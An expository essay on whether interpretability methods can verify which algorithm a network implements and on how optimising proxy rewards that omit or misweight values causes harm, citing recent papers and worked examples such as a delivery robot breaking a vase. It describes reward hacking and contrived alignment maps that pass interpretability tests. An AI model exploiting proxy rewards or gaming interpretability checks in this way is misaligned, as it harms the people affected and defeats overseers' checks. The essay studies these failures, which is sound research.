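The mathematician Max Newman raised this worry in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued a year earlier that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because any collection of things can have any structure if there are enough of them. For example, we can label six pebbles with the six states of the parcel task. We can then define a relation that holds between two pebbles exactly when "fast" leads from the first one's state to the second one's, and do the same for "careful" and "wait". The pebbles now have the structure of the task, and the commuting condition holds perfectly, even though the only fact we used about the pebbles was their number.

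Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in 1988. A rock changes slightly all the time, so over three seconds it passes through three different physical states. If we map these to "shelf", "robot" and "dock", the rock has carried out a careful delivery. Putnam concluded that we can make any ordinary object run any program with finitely many states by choosing a suitable map.

Putnam's map covers only what the rock actually did, not what would have happened if the robot had used "fast" instead. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore required the parts of a physical system to match the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations between them. Agreement under intervention is a requirement of this kind. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that people presumed such requirements would defeat the triviality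 arguments.

### Any algorithm, any network

It is not enough if the map is unrestricted, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved. They were writing about attempts to discover which algorithm a neural network uses. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. An algorithm is a causal model with intermediate variables. A common way to test whether the network uses the algorithm has four steps:

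1. Choose an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates.
2. Assign some of these coordinates to each intermediate variable of the algorithm.
3. Run the network on one input, replace a variable's coordinates with their values from a run on another input, convert the list back into activations, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

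*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of replacements for which the outputs match. A program adjusts the alignment map to maximize this share.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem is that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, some map gives perfect agreement between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
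- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm. It has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that respect the order of the computation, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly on every input.

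Since the algorithm must also perform the task, "any algorithm" means any way of computing the right outputs. The first assumption holds for text and digital images. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, the usual architecture for language models. The third can fail for a language model with a large vocabulary, but earlier research suggests that it usually holds in practice.

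A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network receives two facts, whether the parcel is at the dock and whether the vase is intact, and outputs "success" if both are true. The proposed algorithm stores the vase's condition in a variable $m$ and then combines $m$ with the parcel's position. There are four inputs:

| Input | Parcel at the dock? | Vase intact? | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
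| 1 | no | no | failure |
| 2 | no | yes | failure |
| 3 | yes | no | failure |
| 4 | yes | yes | success |

Suppose the layer has two neurons. We can build the alignment map as follows:

1. Send the activations for input 1 to the coordinates (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
2. Assign the first coordinate to $m$. This works because anyone who knows the input can look up the vase's condition. The second coordinate is spare.
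3. Consider a replacement that puts the first coordinate from input 4 into a run on input 3. The result is (4, 3), which no input produces. The algorithm would combine an intact vase with a parcel at the dock, so the output should be "success".
4. The map doesn't yet say which activations correspond to (4, 3). Pick any unused activations that make the rest of the network output "success".

There are twelve such mixed pairs. Three need activations that lead to "success", and nine need activations that lead to "failure". There are always enough activations, even with infinitely many inputs, because a network is a continuous function. If some activations lead clearly to an output, so do all activations close enough to them, which gives uncountably many to choose from. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

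This construction doesn't depend on how the network reaches its answers. We could also have chosen an algorithm in which $m$ records whether the two facts differ, and which outputs "success" if the parcel is at the dock and the facts don't differ. After a replacement, the map is given the answer the algorithm would produce and returns activations that lead the network to the same answer.

### Aligning untrained networks

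The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether a program can learn one, beginning with a task in which a network is given two pairs of objects and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. They trained a three-layer network to over 99 percent accuracy and compared three kinds of alignment map: maps that leave the coordinates unchanged, linear maps (essentially rotations), and non-linear maps computed by a second, reversible network.

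Two of the algorithms they tested compute whether the objects in one or both pairs are equal. Where the network appeared to store these equalities depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the equalities are stored in earlier layers, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even with an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy for the algorithm with both equalities, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

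The untrained network violates the theorem's last assumption because it can't do the task. But every scored run included a replacement, so the map could always determine the activations from which the network continued.

A third algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in a single later step. Its accuracy stayed around 50 percent with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the program found a map that was over 99 percent accurate on those examples. No two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, so lost information probably didn't cause the low accuracy. They concluded that the reversible network was probably too small to compute the complicated map the proof describes.

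The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one of them gave something to someone, and the model has to supply the other person's name. The algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size. Accuracy was lower for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because late training had made information in their activations harder to extract.

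### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its consequence that, with unrestricted maps, "every neural network implements every algorithm", but they don't think this refutes causal abstraction. On their view, a causal account should let us control a system and predict the effects of changing it, and even a contrived map does both. Anyone who has the map for the vase network can look up which activations to set to make the network behave as if $m$ had changed. Geiger and colleagues therefore keep a minimal definition under which the network does implement the algorithm, but deny that every true claim of this sort is a good explanation.

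A good explanation, they argue, should also predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes have the same relation to each other as two faces do. If the child does this by judging each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the judgements, we can expect success with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A map built by listing known inputs doesn't allow such predictions. The map for the vase network covers four inputs, so we can't use it to predict what the network will do with a fifth, such as a parcel that has fallen on the floor.

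One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. The learned maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also point out that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding suitable maps, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but for the other two equality algorithms and the naming task, the learned maps worked almost perfectly on test data. The difficulty of learning therefore offers less protection than Geiger and colleagues' point suggests.

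The reply adds a second requirement, prediction on new inputs, but the original test remains just as easy to pass. The reply also leaves open which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right choice to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

### Restricting the map

The strictest option is to allow no change of coordinates, so that each variable corresponds to its own group of neurons. This rules out the contrived maps but also misses the many variables that trained networks spread over shared neurons. In earlier work on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues found no such grouping in a trained network, but rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal the algorithm.

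Linear maps are therefore the usual compromise, because they are simple and later layers can easily use the information they extract. But a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss a variable that the network encodes in some other way. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and no linear map can separate the two.

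Researchers disagree about how often this happens in large models. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as non-linear, while Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but multi-dimensional, and say they know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Tests that allow only linear maps can't resolve the dispute, because they rule out non-linear variables from the start. Linear maps can also make a network look better than it is. In the naming experiments, their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

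The alternative is to allow non-linear maps but limit or penalise their complexity. Results from the 410-million-parameter model suggest this would be informative, because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before training began and remained so throughout, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end.

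It is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, small programs trained to read a variable from a network's activations, because a powerful probe can memorise the answers. They proposed correcting for a probe's capacity to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how briefly it can be described, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the debate. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding because of the results for the 410-million-parameter model, but admit that they can't formally justify this. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

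Philosophers have suggested other restrictions, such as allowing only "natural" maps or only maps that fit an independent theory of what the system represents. Geiger and colleagues object that these restrictions need a justification beyond control and intervention, which are the basis of causal abstraction.

### A simple map and too few inputs

A wrong abstraction can also pass with a very simple map. Suppose a robot scans a chip and a printed label on each parcel, and each of them says either "deliver" or "hold". The robot copies the chip's instruction into its memory and acts on it. It also copies the label's instruction into a log, which it never uses. Someone proposes the abstract model

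$$\text{label} \to \text{memory} \to \text{delivery}.$$

The map just reads off these three variables. If the chip and the label agree in every test, the model predicts every run correctly. It also passes when testers intervene on the memory. If both instructions are "hold" and the testers set the memory to "deliver", the robot delivers the parcel, as predicted. But the model is wrong about the cause. If the instruction is "deliver" on the chip and "hold" on the label, the robot delivers the parcel, and the model predicts that it won't.

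Limits on complexity can't exclude this map, since it is linear and about as simple as a map can be. One could add the condition "the chip and the label agree" to the model, and every prediction would be right when that condition holds, which may be all a user needs. But the model would still be wrong about the cause, and a manager who tried to stop a delivery by changing the label would fail.

No finite set of test inputs can remove the problem entirely, because another system could always behave identically on those inputs and differently on some other input. Conclusions about untested inputs therefore need a further assumption, such as that the system treats them the same way as the tested ones. In the robot's case, the obvious test is to change the chip while leaving the label alone. The abstract model leaves out the chip and so implies that this change makes no difference.

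### Disturbing what the map leaves out

This kind of test turned out to be decisive in a July 2026 benchmark by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. (Tiago Pimentel is also a co-author of Sutter and colleagues' paper.) They wanted to know which of the many proposed measures of a good explanation can tell right explanations from wrong ones, so they assembled ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are known:

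- five from physics and ecology: a gas of interacting particles, heat flow in one and two dimensions, a magnetic material, and a population of predators and prey;
- a network of genes;
- four from computing: a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer compiled from a known program.

For each system, they wrote the abstraction map by hand and prepared wrong explanations for comparison. They then evaluated more than thirty metrics from four families. *Observational* metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs. *Functional* metrics compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. *Information-theoretic* metrics measure what information the system's internal states contain. *Causal* metrics compare the two models under intervention. A good metric had to give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a wrong one an error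 of at least 0.15.

Many metrics applied to only some of the systems. Several functional and information-theoretic metrics assigned high errors even to correct explanations, and others failed to detect many incorrect ones. The causal metrics were best at distinguishing correct explanations from incorrect ones, and they applied to the most systems.

Méloux and colleagues also propose a metric, the *causal abstraction error*. Like some earlier measures of approximate abstraction, it averages the error over interventions. It differs in how it treats *unmapped* variables, the concrete variables that the abstraction map ignores. In some samples, the program also overwrites these with random values. The abstract model implies that this has no effect, so any effect on the mapped variables adds to the error.

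Méloux and colleagues built six pairs of small models to see what this adds. In each pair, the wrong explanation looks right under ordinary observation or fails only under particular interventions. The table shows which wrong explanations each of three causal metrics detected.

| What is wrong | Interchange accuracy | Causal abstraction error, unmapped variables left alone | Causal abstraction error, unmapped variables disturbed |
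| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unmapped food supply affects the final number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
| Two unmapped switches turn the output on when they differ | missed | missed | caught |
| An intermediate value is wrong, and a later error cancels it | missed | caught | caught |
| The explanation has $x$ affecting $y$ through $m$, but $m$ has no effect on $y$ | caught | caught | caught |
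| The explanation is wrong only for a value of $m$ that never occurs naturally | caught | caught | caught |
| The explanation has $x$ affecting $y$ directly, but it does so through $m$ | missed | caught | caught |

Only the versions of the causal abstraction error that disturb unmapped variables detected all six errors. None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic metrics detected them consistently.

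The third row shows that a wrong explanation can score high on interchange accuracy. The real system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The wrong explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$, so both give $z = 2x + 3$. If we take the value of $m$ from a run with $x = 3$ and put it into another run, the real system receives 6 and the explanation receives 9, but both give $z = 9$. The error appears only when we set $m$ to the same number in both. With $m = 6$, the real system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

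The benchmark provides only narrow evidence for disturbing unmapped variables, because just two of its ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have any. The case rests mainly on the first two rows of the table, which Méloux and colleagues designed themselves. The reasoning is still strong, because leaving a variable out of an explanation is a claim about that variable, and ordinary runs may never test it.

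If the abstract model of the parcel task leaves out the vase, the vase becomes an unmapped variable, and the program will sometimes break it at random. The test then detects the omission if the models include the true reward, but passes the abstraction if they include only the proxy. It would also pass the abstraction if the concrete model had no vase. The test can therefore detect an omission from the abstract model only if the concrete model contains the omitted variable and some mapped quantity depends on it.

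### How many interventions a test needs

For most of the systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to tell the wrong explanation from the right one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run. For the error at a value that never occurs naturally, disturbing unmapped variables raised the score of the correct explanation too, so the test needed more samples to distinguish the two.

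Rare errors take more samples to find. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random samples all miss the error is $(1 - p)^n$. To bring this below 5 percent, $n$ must be about $3/p$, which is 30 samples if the error affects one input in ten and 3,000 if it affects one in a thousand.

Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on transformers compiled to rank the items in a list. The wrong explanation gave the first item the highest rank instead of the lowest whenever it was the smallest in the list, which happens with probability $1/\ell$ in a list of $\ell$ items. They calculated that a 95 percent chance of detecting the error would take about $2.5\ell$ interventions, and the measured numbers for lists of 2 to 15 items closely followed this linear trend. The number of interventions needed depends on how rare the error is, so a larger network needs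 more only if the error also becomes rarer.

These figures are for maps that people wrote in good faith. Méloux and colleagues concede that their metric evaluates any map it is given and does not by itself rule out contrived maps complex enough to pass. Three features of their method make such maps harder to construct: each abstract variable must have its own group of concrete variables, the program disturbs the leftover variables, and it often intervenes on several variables at once. They say these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The six controlled failures don't test how well the measures work, because in all six the error is in one of the models, not in a map that someone adjusted until the explanation passed.

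## Reward functions that leave out something that matters

In the parcel task, leaving out the vase preserves the proxy reward but not the true reward, which varies within every occupied cell. No function of the tag readings can equal the true reward, even one learned from human ratings.

### The half-spread bound

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the error. Suppose the true reward in a cell ranges from $m$ to $M$. A reward on abstract states gives the whole cell a single number $r$. The distances from $r$ to $m$ and to $M$ add up to at least $M - m$, so

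$$\max(|M - r|,\ |r - m|) \ge \frac{M - m}{2}.$$

The worst error is at least half the spread, and assigning the midpoint achieves this minimum. In the dock cell, the true values are 1 and −1, so any reward function defined on the readings is wrong by 1 or more in at least one of the two states.

All three occupied cells have a spread of 2. Their midpoints are −0.5 for the shelf, −1 for the robot and 0 for the dock, each equal to the proxy reward minus 1. Using these midpoints as the reward reduces the worst error from 2 to 1, but it doesn't change any decisions, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. So the reward with the smallest worst error can still lead to the same bad plan as the proxy.

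### From a wrong reward to a wrong plan

Suppose the parcel starts on the shelf beside an intact vase, the discount factor is 0.9, and rewards count from the first state reached.

- "Fast" takes the parcel to the dock in one step, where it stays. The proxy return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The vase is broken, so the true return is −10.
- "Careful" passes through the robot, which earns 0, and reaches the dock on the second step. Both returns are $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$.

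A planner that maximises the proxy gains 1 by its own measure and loses 19 by the true one.

If a reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward in every state, the optimal policy for that reward loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, as in Ravindran and Barto's bound when the transitions match exactly. For the midpoint reward, this bound is 20, so the actual loss of 19 is close to the worst an error of 1 can cause.

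The same omission is harmless if the vase is already broken, because the proxy's error is then the same everywhere. It is also harmless if the parcel is already on the robot, because "careful" is then best under both rewards. Omission becomes harmful when some available policy makes the omitted quantity worse and earns more proxy reward by doing so. If "fast" took three steps and earned nothing on the way, its proxy return would be 8.1, and the planner would spare the vase only because "careful" happened to have a higher proxy return.

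A designer who knows about the danger can avoid it without recording the vase, by deducting 2 whenever the robot uses "fast" at the shelf. The proxy return of "fast" then falls to 8, so the robot chooses "careful". This reward depends on the action as well as the readings, so the bound above doesn't apply to it directly. The reward is still slightly wrong, because it also makes the robot use "careful" beside a vase that is already broken, which lowers the true return by 1.

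### When two rewards rank policies differently

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. The proxy and the true reward in the parcel task are hackable because they rank "fast" and "careful" in opposite orders.

The main example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

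| True values of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy values | Hackable? | Pair with opposite rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

Leaving out one room is safe here, but not two. Ignoring differences in value is safe if the kitchen is worth 2 but not if it is worth 3. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that an omission is harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

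These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. For the pair in the first row of the table, cleaning only the kitchen, for certain, has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so the pair is now hackable.

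Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. Their result covers any finite Markov decision process and any set of policies that contains an *open* set, which roughly means that it includes policies whose action probabilities can all change slightly without the policy leaving the set. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each state and action is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it. Unless one is constant, two such sums must increase in the same direction to avoid any disagreement over a region with volume.

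The set of all policies that may act randomly contains an open set. The sets of all nearly optimal and all nearly deterministic policies do too, so restricting the policies to either of those sets doesn't help. But in a finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies, every reward function has a non-constant unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently, as long as at least two of the policies lead to different visit counts.

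Unhackability is a very strict standard because one pair of policies is enough to violate it, even if no training process would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, although doing so would produce a large disagreement between a dishwashing reward and human values. The definition also doesn't account for the size of the disagreement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability alone doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. In the cleaning example the disagreement is over half a room, while in the parcel task the loss is 19 when the best possible return from the start is 9.

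### Omitted attributes under a resource limit

Proving that optimisation will do harm, and not just that it could, requires more assumptions about the task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a model in which everything people care about competes for the same resources. A state is a list of $L$ numbers, called *attributes*, and people want more of each.

- The true utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
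- A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The proxy utility depends on fewer than $L$ attributes. It is continuous and rises with each attribute that it includes.
- A robot moves continuously through feasible states, and the proxy utility approaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit.

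Their first theorem is that if the robot's path converges to some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and so increase the proxy further.

Their example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes the designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the attributes' squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the total rises to 20, with each attribute at 5. The proxy can still increase, so the system continues until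 the first two are at about 7.1 and the others at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start, though anyone who stopped checking when it was 20 would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

In this example the minimum of 0 limits the damage. The second theorem gives the condition under which damage can be arbitrarily large. For every number $u$, the states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must form a *compact* set. Loosely, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without running out of resources or letting true utility drop below $u$. The condition holds if and only if, for every $u$, every proxy of the kind described and every attribute it omits, optimisation eventually takes true utility down to $u$ or lower whenever that attribute's minimum is low enough.

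Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, and a state is feasible if $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose a robot maximizes a proxy, $x$ alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, the robot ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If the minimum is −10 instead, happiness rises by only 0.07, to 4.32, while beauty falls by ten units to −10, for a total of about −5.7.

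The parcel task has only six states, so these theorems don't apply to it. The mechanism is similar, except that breaking the vase saves a step only when the parcel is on the shelf, whereas lowering an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model always frees something that can be used to raise the proxy.

### Mitigations and their requirements

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm, under the compactness condition and some assumptions about smoothness and diminishing returns.

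One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes at all. If the proxy equals the true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, the two agree in every state the robot can reach. In the parcel task, this would mean forbidding "fast" next to an intact vase. This is difficult because someone has to enforce the restriction for a large and presumably unknown set of attributes.

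The other is to keep updating the proxy. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, since it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. But suppose the robot gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resource,

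$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}.$$

If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small increases in the proxy also increase true utility. In the example of happiness and beauty, the less plentiful attribute has the higher sensitivity. If happiness starts at 1 and beauty at 4.17, people can use happiness as the proxy until both reach 3.32 and then stop the robot. The robot has to move slowly enough for people to react in time.

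Combining the two methods gives the strongest result. If the proxy always includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and all others stay fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. Updating the proxy in this way requires them to measure each attribute and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest strategy, stopping whenever things start to get worse, requires only a rough sense of the direction of change, but people may lack even this or get it too late. Someone who watched only the tag readings would see a parcel arrive early and have no reason to stop.

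Neth also argues that compactness is too weak a condition, because it doesn't guarantee any harm in the actual situation. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and can't fall below 0, optimising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. For example, the function $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$ is never negative, so it violates compactness. Yet it ranks states exactly as $x + y$ does, and the robot ends in the same inferior state.

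Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum, so the proxy's optimum is not a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, Actual Balance holds, because the total is 6 and no feasible state without beauty totals more than 4.25.

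I find these conditions easier to apply than compactness, because they concern the states that are actually feasible.

### Including every attribute is not enough

These results all concern proxies that leave out an attribute. Neth points out that a proxy can also be too simple even if it depends on every attribute. If the true utility is $\alpha x + \beta y$ and nobody knows the weights, people may use $x + y$. A proxy may also measure something different that happens to correlate with what people want.

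Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues study the first possibility in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (August 2026). They call a proxy *$\eta$-catastrophic* if every optimiser, as its power grows without limit, brings the expected true value down to $\eta$ or lower. A *tradeoff proxy* is continuous and rises with every attribute that people care about, but may weigh the attributes differently. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible combinations of attributes in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible combinations are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some combination on the frontier has a true value of $\eta$ or less.

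In the example of happiness and beauty, with both at least 0, the lowest true value on the frontier is 4.25, at the two ends. The proxy $20x + y$ includes both attributes, but it is maximised at the same end as $x$ alone, where there is no beauty, so adding the missing attribute with a small weight achieves nothing here. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose AI system takes into account both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some tradeoff proxy, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Still, the theorem shows that optimisation always leads to the frontier, so the result can't be worse than the worst point there.

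Their other results concern errors in individual states. Suppose there are $N$ states with values from 0 to 1, and training guarantees only that the proxy is wrong in at most a fraction $\beta$ of them. If the true values are not all equal and none is 1, a fully catastrophic proxy exists if and only if $\beta \ge 1/N$. Changing the worst state's value to 1 and leaving the others unchanged produces such a proxy.

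They illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction, where an AI system sets two switches:

| Train 1 | Train 2 | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| straight | straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| straight | turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| turns | straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| turns | turns (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right in three of four states, but it assigns its highest value to the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 states, and a proxy that was right in all but one could still be catastrophic. If $k$ states are perfect and the true value takes at least three different values, the threshold rises to $(k + 1)/N$, because a catastrophic proxy must also undervalue every perfect state.

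Cross and colleagues consider continuous value functions that range from 0 to 1, over states that vary continuously. They require that a proxy differ from the true value by more than a chosen tolerance only with a chosen small probability. However small the tolerance and the probability are, some proxy that meets this condition is catastrophic, provided that the sampling distribution has a density. That proxy has a very narrow spike at the worst state.

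The railway proxy is catastrophic in Cross and colleagues' sense, but it omits nothing, since it depends on the full state and could have given the crash any value. The constant-on-cells test can show only that a correct reward exists on a given description, not that the reward someone has written down is correct. The parcel proxy does omit something, but it isn't catastrophic, because it gives the dock the same top value whether the vase is intact or broken, and some optimisers would end with the vase intact. The planner breaks the vase because that is quicker, but Cross and colleagues' model has no steps that take time.

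These theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their model doesn't include a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce, which would be needed to estimate the risk. I think this gap is an important reason to worry less about the results, though it is less reassuring when a powerful optimiser searches for exactly the states where the proxy is too high.

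### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a requirement that a proxy must meet to be safe when a highly capable agent optimises it. The requirement concerns how much information the proxy contains, not how accurate it is. Their theorems cover *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them, so they would not apply to a deduction for using "fast".

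They measure safety against two baselines. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the task is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. A capable agent that optimises a random reward function does far more damage, because it can rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two baselines.

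Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best reward function that contains no information about the task. Let $p$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, with which a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments. If the proxy $\hat r$ leads to an expected true reward of at least $V^\dagger$, the information it carries about the true reward $r^*$ satisfies

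$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right), \qquad D(a \,\|\, b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1 - a) \log_2 \frac{1 - a}{1 - b}.$$

The factor $D$ reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ arises because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, $D$ is about 2.3 and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. That is not much data, so the requirement is prohibitive only if the numbers are far more extreme. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are, suggesting that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

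A proxy can meet the requirement and still lead to the worst attainable result when optimised. For example, the reward $-r^*$ contains all the information about $r^*$, but optimising it minimises $r^*$. Unlike the half-spread bound, the theorem does not limit the proxy's error in any particular outcome.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second version relaxes this by dividing outcomes into known cells, with true rewards that are constant within each cell and independent between cells. In this version, $p$ is the probability of reaching a cell, which tends to lower the bound. Because it assumes that rewards are constant within cells, this version doesn't cover a division that ignores something important.

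Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies and outcomes. Under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy that contains at most that many and still lets an agent do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the agent optimises it only weakly.

### Experiments with misspecified rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what happens as optimisation gets stronger. They wrote nine proxy reward functions for the Atari game Riverraid and for simulations of road traffic, COVID-19 response and blood glucose control, and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. They sorted the proxies into three types.

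| Type of error | Example | Proxies | Cases where the true reward fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misweighting: the right considerations with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: the right quantity over too small an area or period | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

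A scope error counts as an omission here because nothing outside the measured area can affect the proxy. Misweighting doesn't count, and corresponds to Cross and colleagues' tradeoff proxies. Some proxies in the ontological group clearly omit something, such as the COVID-19 proxy that leaves out political cost, and others don't. Nine proxies are too few to conclude that one type is more dangerous than another.

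In the traffic simulation, some cars have to merge onto a highway. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all ten might travel at 20 metres per second. If it never merges, the other nine might travel at 25 while it stands still, for an average of 22.5. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to block the ramp, which raised the average speed and lengthened the average commute. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

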